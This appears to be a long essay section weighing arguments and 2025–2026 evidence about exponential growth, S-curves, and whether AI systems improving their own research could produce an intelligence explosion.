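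Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth never stays exponential. It follows a logistic curve, in which the speed of growth depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room remains below a ceiling. Rabbits in a fenced field are a standard example. At first more rabbits means more breeding, and the population multiplies. Later the grass runs short and the population levels off, so the graph looks like a stretched S. In symbols,

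growth per period = r × X × (1 − X/M),

where X is the present size, r is the initial rate of growth and M is the ceiling. While X is tiny compared with M, the bracket is almost 1 and the growth is almost exactly exponential.

Suppose that something starts at 1 and grows at a rate of 0.5 per period.

| Period | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
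| 6 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 148 | 129 | 146 |
| 20 | 22,026 | 957 | 6,878 |

At period 6 the first two curves differ by 2%, less than the error in most historical data. Someone with only the early figures cannot tell whether there is a ceiling, let alone how high it is. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the levelling off by less than five periods.

Modis thinks nobody could confuse the two curves once they differ by 15%, which happens when growth has reached about 13% of its ceiling, at period 10 in this example. A trend that has visibly started to bend therefore has roughly a sevenfold increase left, whereas Kurzweil expects increases in the billions. Modis also says that any trend already transforming society must have reached about a tenth of its ceiling, because a smaller one would be as vulnerable as a seedling to a rabbit. This claim is weak because the world's computing power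 in 1970 was far less than a millionth of today's, yet computers already kept banks' accounts and helped astronauts reach the Moon.

Long-running trends sometimes bend soon after someone extrapolates them. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula that fitted almost two thousand years of population estimates. According to the formula, the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The growth rate began to fall within about a decade, and the population on that date was a little over eight billion.

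### Kurzweil's chain of technologies

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that another technology then takes over. Calculating machines used electromechanical parts, then relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits, each continuing the improvement as the last neared its limits. If three technologies in a row each bring a thousandfold improvement, the total is a billionfold. American oil production, one of Modis's own examples, later followed a somewhat similar pattern. It declined for decades after 1970, and then fracking raised it to new records.

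Modis answers that a series of small S-curves forms a larger one, which also has a ceiling. Italians, for instance, built their railways in three waves and then largely stopped. But a country has only so much room for railways, and the equivalent limit for computing is less obvious. Kurzweil agrees that physics sets a limit, but he thinks it lies too far beyond the Singularity to affect the forecast. He and Modis therefore disagree about the height of the ceiling, which no one can determine from the early part of a curve.

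Several of the ceilings Modis predicted were too low. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise less than eightfold. His latest example, Intel's Poulson processor, had about 3 billion. Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI chip announced in 2024, has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon, so even one piece has more than 30 times as many as Poulson. Modis also thought that Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but it is now above 90%. He was still right about the shape of that curve, since Internet use cannot pass 100% and must eventually level off.

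### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil also argued that acceleration is much older than computers. *The Singularity Is Near* includes a chart of major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal position of each dot shows how long ago the event happened, and its height shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, with each step multiplying the time by ten. The dots lie close to a straight line, and the gaps between events shrink from hundreds of millions of years to a few decades.

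The biologist PZ Myers objected to the choice of events. In a passage quoted in *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), he pointed out that mammals, primates and humans are steps in our own ancestry, and that one could find similar steps in the ancestry of cows. "Were they on course to the Singularity?" he asked. If people count only the branches that lead to themselves, evolution will seem to have been moving toward them. World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil’s exponential mythology* (2009) makes a similar complaint about the modern end of the chart, which includes the personal computer but leaves out spaceflight.

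Kurzweil had expected this kind of criticism. He also plotted 15 lists of important events by different authors, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, and they showed much the same acceleration. This is a good answer to the suspicion that he chose events to fit his line. But Modis, who supplied the lists, says only 12 were independent. One came without dates, which Modis added himself, and another consisted of his own guesses.

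Even 12 independent authors could share a bias towards recent events. If people remember fewer events the further back they look, events will seem to crowd towards the present even when the pace of change is constant. Modis describes being told that he should have included Facebook, which was "just as important as the Internet". He wondered whether Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone will in a thousand years. Modis later argued that the greatest milestones are unlikely to have been forgotten. That is plausible for the printing press but much less so for the Stone Age, from which we have no records of what people found important.

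### Why the chart points to "now" in any year

Kevin Kelly found a problem with the chart that would remain even if everyone agreed on the events. Because it measures time backwards from the present, the straight line always ends at the present.

Someone in 2026 could list events from 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, with gaps of 900 and 90 years between them. Extending the line through these events puts further ones one year, five weeks and less than four days ago, with infinitely many more before today. Someone in 1800 who listed events from 800, 1700 and 1790 would have had the same gaps and concluded that the Singularity was due in 1800. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium that he wrote in 2006 and reposted this year, Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing such a chart in 1800 (Franklin died in 1790). Kelly took the idea from Kevin Drum (2005), a blogger at the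 Washington Monthly. Drum had extended Kurzweil's line by about 30 years, to 2005, and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

Kelly's argument does assume that people in every period see recent events crowding together in the same way. If events had really been converging on 2045, with each gap a tenth of the one before, the events on Franklin's chart would all have been at least about 2,200 years apart, and he would not have seen them crowding into recent decades. Old forecasts are a useful check on this assumption. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams calculated that the phases of history were shortening so quickly that human thought would reach its limit in 1921. This is only one case, but it suggests that the present also looked special a century ago.

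Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He said the chart shows only that change has accelerated in the past, and that forecasting requires putting time on an ordinary scale and checking that new technologies will be available to continue the trend. He also said that by "singularity" he did not mean a point of infinite growth. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. The Internet's later growth from 10 million nodes to 80 million changed the world, although the two stretches look identical on a logarithmic graph.

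This also answers an objection from the historian Michael Bess. Kurzweil claims that at the rate of progress in 2000, the advances of the whole twentieth century would take only 20 years, the next equal advance 14 years, and the one after that seven. Bess objects in *Appendix L* that if each advance took half as long as the last, an endless series of them would fit into 28 years, which is absurd. Kurzweil can say that he never meant the halving to continue forever. But his reply to Kelly means that the milestone chart cannot date anything, so the year 2045 has to come from the trends in computing.

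### Three measurements of a slowdown

Other critics argued that progress had already slowed. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, took a published history of science and technology and divided the number of important events in each year by the world's population. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, reported that innovation per person peaked in 1873 and American patents per person in 1916. He estimated that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit, and that by 2024 innovation per person would fall below its highest rate in the Dark Ages.

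Kurzweil told Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, that Huebner's list of events was arbitrary, though the same criticism could be made of Kurzweil's own milestone chart. John Smart, the futurist behind "transcension", suggested that computers now do much of the innovating where people do not see it. Huebner replied that an innovation historians of technology do not notice is probably minor.

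Huebner's results depend heavily on dividing by population. His fitted curve gives around 16 innovations per billion people in 1873, or about 23 a year for the whole world. By 2005 the rate had dropped to seven per billion, but the population had reached 6.5 billion, which makes about 45 a year. The total had roughly doubled, and the total matters more for how fast the world changes. Still, doubling in 130 years is growth of only half a per cent a year, far slower than Kurzweil describes.

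The patent figures have held up less well. Reason (2005) noted that the rate had fallen by half by 1985 but was back to 75% of its peak by 1999. In 2019 Americans received about 510 patents per million people, compared with fewer than 400 in 1916. The rise doesn't prove that Americans have become more inventive, because companies now patent software and often file patents to protect themselves from lawsuits. For similar reasons, the earlier fall was poor evidence of a decline in inventiveness.

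The economist Robert Gordon made a stronger case in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). American output per hour of work grew 2.8% a year between 1920 and 1970, but only 1.6% a year between 1970 and 2014, as computers spread. Gordon thinks the inventions of the late nineteenth century, such as electricity, the car and running water, changed life in ways that can't be repeated. In an earlier paper he asked readers whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002 or their running water and indoor toilets.

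Crooked Timber's *Singularity review repost* (2012) describes the same unevenness. The reviewer had ordered Kurzweil's book from America and had to wait for it to come by ship, about as long as a great-grandfather would have, although anyone could download many other books in minutes.

Gordon's figures are a serious problem for Kurzweil's idea that exponential growth in computing speeds up everything else, because computing power rose enormously while productivity growth fell. One reply is that economic statistics miss the value of free services such as search engines. In 2017 the economist Chad Syverson estimated that the slowdown since 2004 had cost the United States nearly $3 trillion a year in lost output, far more than most estimates of what those services are worth.

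Modis's third measure of change used the milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that the greatest milestones were equally important. The change each brings is therefore proportional to one divided by the time until the next. The cluster that includes nuclear energy and the transistor (about 1949) came 46 years before the Internet (about 1995), which gives the cluster a value of 1/46, or 0.022.

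He then fitted both kinds of curve to the results. They matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The exponential put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the logistic put the next two in 2033 and 2078. When Modis returned to the question for a conference in Prague in September 2021, he found no new milestone of that rank. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, concludes that change is at its peak and will soon begin to slow.

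He has since changed part of this. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023. That makes the logistic forecast ten years too late and the exponential one 14 years too early. The exponential still did worse, because it also predicted four more milestones by 2021, which did not occur. But neither result is strong evidence. By Modis's own account, the six most recent milestones largely determine his forecasts, and almost any S-curve with three adjustable numbers can be made to fit so few points. He now expects the next milestone around 2050. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, forecasts that AI will have more impact than the Internet, and calls it an open question whether the acceleration will continue.

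### Growth, productivity and computing in 2025 and 2026

Huebner and Gordon were describing a world without capable AI, so their figures are now mostly of historical interest. American output per hour grew by about 2% a year between late 2019 and late 2025, up from 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle. Gordon had forecast 1.2% a year for 2015 to 2040, so he has been too pessimistic so far, although 2% is an ordinary rate by twentieth-century standards.

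The world economy does not show an explosion either. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.2% for that year and 3.1% for 2026, below the average of 3.7% for the two decades before the pandemic. Mathematics research has changed much faster, as OpenAI's release of 722 papers in October 2026 showed, but proofs add little to measured output. New technologies can also take a long time to affect the statistics. American factories did not get most of the benefit of electricity until the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened, because their owners had to redesign the buildings around electric motors.

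The data on computing are mixed. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the computing power of the leading machines had doubled every nine months since 2019, faster than Moore's law, but that their cost had doubled roughly every year. Much of the growth therefore came from spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a combined $650 billion or so in 2026, mostly in data centres. Kurzweil's law is about how much computation a dollar buys. He wrote in 2005 that this was doubling every year, whereas the research group Epoch AI has put the improvement for AI chips at about 30% a year, which means doubling in under three years. The gain is larger if one counts the low-precision arithmetic that AI models can use.

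The size of the economy limits spending on computers. The largest machine in the study by Pilz and colleagues cost about $7 billion. If the cost doubled every year from 2025, a single machine would cost nearly $29 trillion by 2037, almost as much as the American economy produced in 2025. This growth will have to slow well before 2045 unless the price of computation falls much faster or AI makes the economy far larger.

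### Why an intelligence explosion does not depend on the charts

Good's argument does not depend on a trend, and Vinge's depends on one only for its date. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, reduces Vinge's reasoning to three steps: computers become at least as intelligent as people, perhaps within 100 years; they rapidly improve themselves; and the world changes beyond recognition. Modis could be right about every curve he has drawn without refuting any of these steps, though slower progress in hardware would delay the first.

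Past curves are also a poor guide to what would happen after the first step, because they record what human researchers achieved. Huebner suggested that innovation per person might have declined because inventors were reaching the limits of the human brain rather than of technology, and he listed AI among the inventions that might raise the rate again. If he was right about the brain, the slowdown he measured is a reason to expect faster progress once machines do the research. Kurzweil's charts are also weak evidence for an explosion, because a century of smooth growth under human engineers doesn't show that machines could speed it up. That depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

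Modis's logistic curve might still apply to machines that improve themselves, since they would need energy and materials. But a limit on their intelligence would prevent a Singularity only if it were low enough. If machine intelligence levelled off at a thousand times the human level, Modis would be right about the shape of the curve, but everything Vinge feared could already have happened.

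## Will AI improve itself without limit?

An intelligence explosion requires a machine that can design a better machine, and each round of improvement must make the next come faster. Sceptics used to base their arguments about whether this would happen on computer chips, chess programs and the history of science. There is now direct evidence as well, because AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, but the companies that hold most of this evidence have published only part of it.

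### A simple model

Let I stand for the intelligence of machines that do their own research. A common model is

dI/dt = k·I^p.

The left side is the speed at which intelligence grows. k sets the general pace, and p measures how strongly extra intelligence speeds up further growth. In the table, I starts at 1 and k is 0.1.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
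| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

With p above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. With p equal to 1, growth is exponential and all doublings take equally long. With p below 1, each doubling takes longer, but growth never stops. At p = 0.5, the value of I still reaches 100 at time 180, compared with 46 for p = 1 and 18 for p = 1.5. A sceptic who showed that p is below 1 would therefore refute the explosion but would not rule out superintelligence.

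As with S-curves, the cases are hard to tell apart from early data, because at time 5 the highest figure is only 14% above the lowest. A jump in k can also be mistaken for p being above 1. If engineers find a better training method, progress speeds up once and then continues at the new pace. Much of the argument about 2026 is over whether k has jumped or p is above 1.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise far beyond the human level, from an intelligence singularity, which would be infinite intelligence in finite time. He thinks that physics probably rules out the singularity, but that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that an explosion could still transform the planet. Hutter also quotes an argument that Yudkowsky made in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and machines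 running on those computers take over the research. The next doubling takes two years, then one year, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is the model with p = 2, and it assumes that research needs nothing except thought.

Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that the shape of the curve depends on the units. Exponential growth becomes a straight line if you measure intelligence by its logarithm, so p means little until we specify how to measure I. Economists partly avoid this problem by measuring the efficiency of AI algorithms as the amount of computation needed to train a model to a fixed standard. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell about 700-fold in seven years.

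### Would a cleverer machine be a better designer?

The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's argument its most careful defence in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He assumed that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which roughly means that p is at least 1. He answered the objection that returns might diminish by arguing that small differences between people already have large effects. His example was Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. The example is suggestive, but Turing also relied on other people's mathematics and engineering.

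Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves expected diminishing returns. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They thought this "complexity brake" would slow the study of human cognition, and that nobody could write software as intelligent as a person without first understanding cognition. Kurzweil replied that much of the brain repeats the same patterns, and that IBM's quiz-playing program Watson had got its knowledge by reading documents.

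Allen and Greaves were wrong that AI had to wait for a science of the mind, since companies have built models that prove theorems without first working out how people think. The "complexity brake" they described may still exist, because each improvement to a model could require more knowledge than the last, even if none of that knowledge is about brains.

Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but gave six reasons to doubt that their intelligence would grow without limit.

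| Walsh's argument | A reply |
|---|---|
| Speed is not intelligence: a dog that thought faster still couldn't play chess | A machine that can already do research gets more done if it runs faster |
| The human level is not a special threshold | The threshold that matters is the ability to do AI research, wherever that lies |
| Being good at a task is different from being good at improving yourself | Machines now do some of the research that improves them |
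| Each improvement may be smaller than the last | They may also get larger, and only measurement can settle it |
| Intelligence may have a ceiling | Nothing suggests that the ceiling is close to the human level |
| Some problems are too hard for any computer | People face the same limits, and a machine only has to do better than people |

Walsh considered the argument about self-improvement one of the strongest. Chalmers had written that if machine learning produced a human-level AI, people would probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. Walsh replied that deep learning had become very good at recognising speech without getting any better at deep learning, and that all the improvements had come from human effort. That was true in 2016. By 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, had found algorithms that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. The gain was small,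 but it means that people are no longer the only source of improvements.

Walsh's argument from diminishing returns is still open. If the first generation adds half of the original intelligence, and each later one adds half as much as the generation before, the total never exceeds twice the original. Assuming that gains shrink this way is a much stronger claim than assuming that p is below 1, since even at p = 0.5 intelligence grows without limit. Walsh did not say why the gains should shrink so fast.

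Computational complexity has turned out to be less of an obstacle than experts thought. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the number of steps needed to solve a standard logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Walsh is still right that no computer can solve an undecidable problem, but machines can outdo their designers without doing so.

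### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, a French AI researcher then at Google, argued that a mind works only together with a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and children who grow up without human contact do not develop ordinary human abilities. Chollet thought that most of what makes people capable is stored outside them in language, tools and books, so a cleverer brain in the same surroundings would soon reach the limits of those surroundings.

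Chollet added that self-improving systems already exist and do not improve explosively. In science, for example, new instruments and methods help scientists do more science, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially, but he judged that the rate of important discoveries had stayed roughly constant. He expected the first superhuman AI to be another step in the same steady progress.

Yudkowsky answered that people and chimpanzees can live in much the same forest, but only people built rockets. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed the accumulated human knowledge of Go after a few days of playing against itself. Go has fixed rules and a computer can check who won, so the example is strongest for fields with those features.

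The best recent evidence for Chollet is an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han took the best publicly known recipe for building a language model from each year between 2019 and 2025, along with a public collection of training text from each year, and trained models on different combinations. Better data, which corresponds to the surroundings in Chollet's argument, had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs, which correspond to the brain, had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. However, they used small models and tested only the first stage of training. AI systems can also help to write the exercises that later models learn from, so a machine may be able to improve its own surroundings.

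### Ideas that get harder to find

The American philosopher David Thorstad makes the most thorough recent case for low returns in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He relies partly on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity across the American economy had fallen 41-fold since the 1930s. If the same holds for AI, machines would have to become much better researchers just to keep progress steady.

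The figure for chips is less discouraging than it sounds. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the roughly 43 years that Bloom and colleagues studied, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the last. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, and each doubling had made them even 15% more productive as researchers, progress would have sped up. The economy-wide figure supports the opposite conclusion, because research became 41 times less productive while the economy's overall efficiency rose only a few times over. The answer for AI depends on which of the two it resembles, and Cunningham and colleagues put it in between. They estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent improving them have both roughly tripled each year. If the two rose exactly in step, p would be almost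 exactly 1.

Thorstad also cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But Walsh's point about units works against the sceptic here, because the chess scale is itself logarithmic. A player who leads by 400 points is favoured by ten to one, and one who leads by 800 by a hundred to one, so linear gains in rating mean exponential growth in the odds of winning.

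Thorstad's other main argument is about bottlenecks. Suppose AI could do nine-tenths of a research project instantly, while people did the remaining tenth at their old speed. The project would finish ten times sooner, but further improvement in the AI would make no difference until it could also do the human part. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a mathematical model, therefore separates progress that gets more research out of each chip from progress that shrinks the share of tasks only people can do. Even if efficiency gains made it possible to run a million copies of today's AI, a project that needs every task done would still be held up by the human ones.

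### Does computing power limit research?

AI research also uses an enormous amount of computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) sets out when a "software-only" explosion could happen, in which machines get cleverer while the number of chips stays the same. If thinking can easily replace experiments, an explosion needs only that machines improve faster than ideas get harder to find. Otherwise, ideas must become easier to find as knowledge grows. Whitfill and Wu think that implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

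To find out which case is real, they looked at what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They measured the elasticity of substitution, which is how far a company switches from one input to another when relative prices change. At an elasticity of 2.58, a company whose wages rose 10% relative to the price of computing would use about 28% more computing power per employee. At an elasticity of zero, it would use the same amount per employee as before.

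Whitfill and Wu reached opposite conclusions with two models. In the first, the elasticity was 2.58, so computing power would not prevent an explosion. The second counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Such experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew faster than the price of computing fell. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that a software-only explosion would soon stall. The two models differ in whether they assume researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

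The data can't settle the question. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of what it spent on training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%. An error in the assumed ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, it could bias both results.

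Matthew Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) is a more direct test of whether thinking can replace experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the experiments and drew the conclusions on eight open-ended AI research problems, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. It needed less than half as much computing power to make the same progress as the best human attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that they were well behind the experts at the start of the year. This counts against the common sceptical view that machines lack "research taste", the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. It also makes Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic model less likely, though these problems were far smaller than training a leading model.

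Getting better at choosing which ideas to test can speed up research only so much. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, shows this with a model in which every test takes a fixed time and intelligence only affects which idea an agent tests next. An agent that always picks the best idea can be at most ten times as fast as one that does so a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, and 9.4 when they were fast, as on a computer. The limit follows from the assumption that intelligent agents can't invent quicker tests, although intelligent people sometimes do. Still, slow tests plausibly hold back progress more than fast ones, and tests in AI research are fast.

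### What the companies' own figures show

In May 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged (Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and not their quality. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, eight times the code still implies that researchers became more than twice as productive. Anthropic also compared Claude with its researchers at deciding what to do next in a project. In April 2026 its best model made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

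These figures show that AI is helping, which is a weaker claim than that the help feeds on itself. Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how much help would be enough. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and reasoned roughly like this:

1. In the past, 1% more research effort has made AI algorithms about 1% more efficient.
2. Algorithms that are 1% more efficient raise a model's score by about 0.065 points.
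3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least another 1%.
4. One full point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%.

Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points over models from early 2025. That is a gain of 9% per point. Passing the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is probably an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point is growing. On this evidence, p was still below 1 in the summer of 2026. The estimate is very rough and leaves out the extra chips that companies buy with revenue from AI.

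### Has progress sped up?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at the question. The investigators spent 11 weeks on the assessment and saw results for unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

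METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. If METR is right, this weakens Thorstad's argument, at least in the short run. But outsiders can't check the finding, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz says the analysis of bottlenecks was among the parts removed, in an alarmed account of the findings titled *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Salvaggio adds that Anthropic had commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

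The LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a less dramatic explanation. It argues that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI agents doing research, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models doubled their pace only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. Each company would then have had one jump in k. METR's finding partly fits this explanation, since the investigators thought factors other than AI assistance mattered more in late 2025.

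OpenAI's figures seem to show a second jump. Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any training in reasoning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. These rates mean that perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, had been falling by about 2% a year and was now falling by about 14%.

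Another LessWrong user, gw (2026), offers an explanation in *gw's Shortform* that does not involve AIs doing research. OpenAI had failed for two years to make this stage of training work at a larger scale. Its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If a company releases two years of accumulated human progress in a few months, the curve bends sharply and then returns to normal.

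METR researchers wrote on 5 December that OpenAI's perplexity breaks with its old trend but two broad indexes of capability do not (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use extra time to think. Perplexity can also miss progress. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Most of the difference came from later training, which pretraining loss leaves out, as Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

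Two companies have each seen an acceleration, on different measures, and both accelerations can be explained without p ever rising above 1. AI does contribute to AI research, contrary to what some sceptics expected, but those who deny that the contribution compounds may still be right.

### Mathematics and the laboratory

Nobody disputes that mathematics has accelerated. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, describes how the prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by djbinder on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

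This seriously weakens Chollet's picture of steady progress. Mathematicians had worked on some of these problems for generations, so new ideas had become very hard to find, yet AI found them. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not make the next model more capable, and mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check every step. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a "narrow" acceleration in fields where checking is easy, including software and algorithm design, while progress elsewhere stays slow. Because AI research is largely software, narrow acceleration could be enough to complete Good's loop of self-improvement without soon transforming medicine or the economy.

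*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) reports a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain who work with AI. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while only 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking, which is what Thorstad would expect. A chemist with more ideas, for example, still has to wait for reactions to finish.

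Progress can continue despite a backlog, since the scientists may be testing better ideas than before. But a backlog means that the speed of AI is a poor guide to the speed of everything else, including the laboratory work and clinical trials on which Kurzweil's hopes for longer lives depend.

### Who has changed their mind

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was for decades one of the best-known doubters. In 2007 he compared the books of Kurzweil and Moravec to good food blended with dog excrement, so that nobody could separate the two. He thought machines with human intelligence were probably hundreds of years away. In a podcast interview released at the end of June 2023, he said that language models had overturned some of his core beliefs, that AI might soon far surpass people, and that this terrified him. He had changed his mind about how hard it is to build an intelligent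 machine, but he offered no new argument that such machines would improve themselves without limit.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who carried out the study of training data with Jerry Han, changed his mind about self-improvement. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. His inference is reasonable if AI research is like mathematics, but less so if it depends on large experiments.

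Professional forecasters were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Ege Erdil, one of the critics of Yudkowsky and Soares, still expects slower change. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, a week after the Riemann proof, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for the full automation of work was 2040. Erdil has long argued that progress depends on more computing power and data as well as better algorithms, and nothing that happened in 2026 refutes that. But a 20% chance within about two years is much less sceptical than Allen's view in 2011 or Walsh's in 2016, and some people now called sceptics would once have seemed enthusiasts.

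### The measurements that would decide it

The most informative number would be how much each gain in capability adds to research when computing power is held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. If their other estimates are right, a rise in the gain per point on their index from 9% to more than 15% would mean that p had passed 1.

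They also propose an experiment that would help decide between Whitfill and Wu's two models. A company would randomly give some teams extra researchers and others extra computing power, then compare the results. Because this is expensive, the company could instead use AI systems as the extra researchers, or ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the staff alone achieved almost nothing, computing power would be the bottleneck.

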